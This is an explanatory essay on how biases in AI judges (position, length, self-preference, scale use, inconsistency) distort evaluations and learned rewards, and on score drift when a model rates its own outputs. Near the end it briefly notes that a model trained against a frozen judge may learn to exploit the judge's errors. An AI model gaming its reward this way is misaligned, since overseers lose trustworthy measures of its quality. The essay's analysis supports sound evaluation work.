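Human labels can also correct a judge's average without correcting its individual scores. Suppose a judge accepts 80 percent of 10,000 answers, and on a random sample it accepts 10 percentage points more than human checkers do. Subtracting 10 points gives an estimate of 70 percent. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that this estimate is unbiased, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a related correction can be more precise than using the same human labels to estimate the rate directly. This is useful for measuring a model, but training a reward model requires identifying which answers the judge wrongly accepted.

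### Which biases change the order of answers

| Departure | Effect on the learned reward |
|---|---|
| Generous or strict scoring | Adds a constant and keeps the order |
| Using only part of the scale | Changes the spacing and keeps the order, apart from ties |
| Random inconsistency | Usually averages out with enough ratings |
| Position bias | Can change the order, but cancels if the judge sees both orders |
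| Preference for length or style | Changes the order |
| Self-preference | Changes the order of answers by different models |

Differences in how judges use a rating scale don't matter when we compare answers to one prompt scored by one judge. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a judge that uses all five points of a scale and another that uses only the top three. But pooling their scores can change the order of the answers, as it can with strict and generous human raters.

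The judge's prompt can also shift the rating scale. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) varied the example verdicts in the prompt of a judge that accepts or rejects answers. When most examples were acceptances, the measured accuracy of the same answers rose by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark. An equal skew towards rejection had no such effect.

AI judges can rate the same answer differently even when given the same prompt. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had models score the same answers three times and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, Llama 3.1 reached 0.27 and DeepSeek-R1 0.51, well below the usual standard of 0.8. Average scores vary much less. In *MÖVE* (2026), GPT-4o mini scored 200 items per task ten times, and the 95 percent intervals for its average scores were at most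 0.021 wide. A reward model trained on many ratings benefits from the same averaging.

Position bias can be large. Xu and colleagues estimate that Claude Sonnet 4.6 would pick the first of two equally good answers about 81 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-chat about 8 percent. If the judge sees each pair in only one order, this bias looks like a difference in quality. *BayesJudge* (2026) proves that showing the judge both orders makes it possible to separate the bias from quality, as long as the bias is the same for every pair.

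Xu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate version in every pair with equal content, though it penalised obvious padding. Of the 15 judges they tested, five of the cheaper ones seemed to have a strong bias towards elaboration, while the most capable ones had little or none. They tested some of the most capable judges on only one to three sets of answers, where quality was easy to define as the number of true statements minus the number of false ones.

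The evidence on self-preference, the tendency of AI judges to favour their own answers, is mixed, partly because a good model's answers may deserve the high scores it gives them. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), three of ten judges scored their own answers significantly higher and two scored them significantly lower, but the paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappears under controls. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing how different judges rank the same medical answer. All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. Revealing who wrote each answer slightly reduced the gap, so hiding the names offers little protection. A judge can favour its own answers without recognising them, since a model that considers short answers best may both write short answers and prefer them.

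Asking an AI judge to compare two answers directly seems to detect small differences in quality better than asking it to score each one separately, but it also magnifies small differences in style. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 could score answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and 67 percent of pairs tied. When it compared the tied answers directly, it picked the better one 78.5 percent of the time. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found that irrelevant features, such as an assertive tone, flipped comparisons more often than they flipped the order of single scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) also found that judges often changed their choice between answers that had nearly equal scores.

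### Models that rate their own outputs

A model can also rate its own answers and then train on those ratings, which changes both its answers and how it rates them. Suppose its answers average 6 out of 10 in the first round and 8 in the second. The answers may have improved, or the model may now give the same answers higher ratings. Developers can check by having the new model rate the first-round answers. If those now average 7.5, 1.5 points of the increase come from the change in how the model rates answers.

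Comparing answers within each round cancels out how generously the model rates in that round, just as per-prompt constants cancel, but it doesn't remove changes in which kinds of answers the model rates higher. If each round makes the model rate long answers slightly higher relative to short ones, the reward for length will also grow each round. Re-rating old answers can show that their order has changed, but not which order is right.

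The scores alone can't prevent this drift. A model that gives 10 to whatever it writes is consistent, like the greedy pair, in which a person wants whatever she does. Developers can keep the meaning of the scores fixed by using a frozen copy of the model as the judge, but this also preserves the judge's errors, and the model may learn to exploit them as training continues.

Correcting those errors requires evidence from outside the loop, such as tests that run the model's code or new human checks in each round. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) argues that self-improving agents need deterministic checks such as those tests. However, experts scored only 15 of the paper's own 54 code samples, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with another model's labels.

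People also have to keep checking the judge's ratings as the model changes. If they approved its ratings of first-round answers, that is only weak evidence that its fifth-round ratings are good, because by then the model may be writing kinds of answers that nobody has checked.
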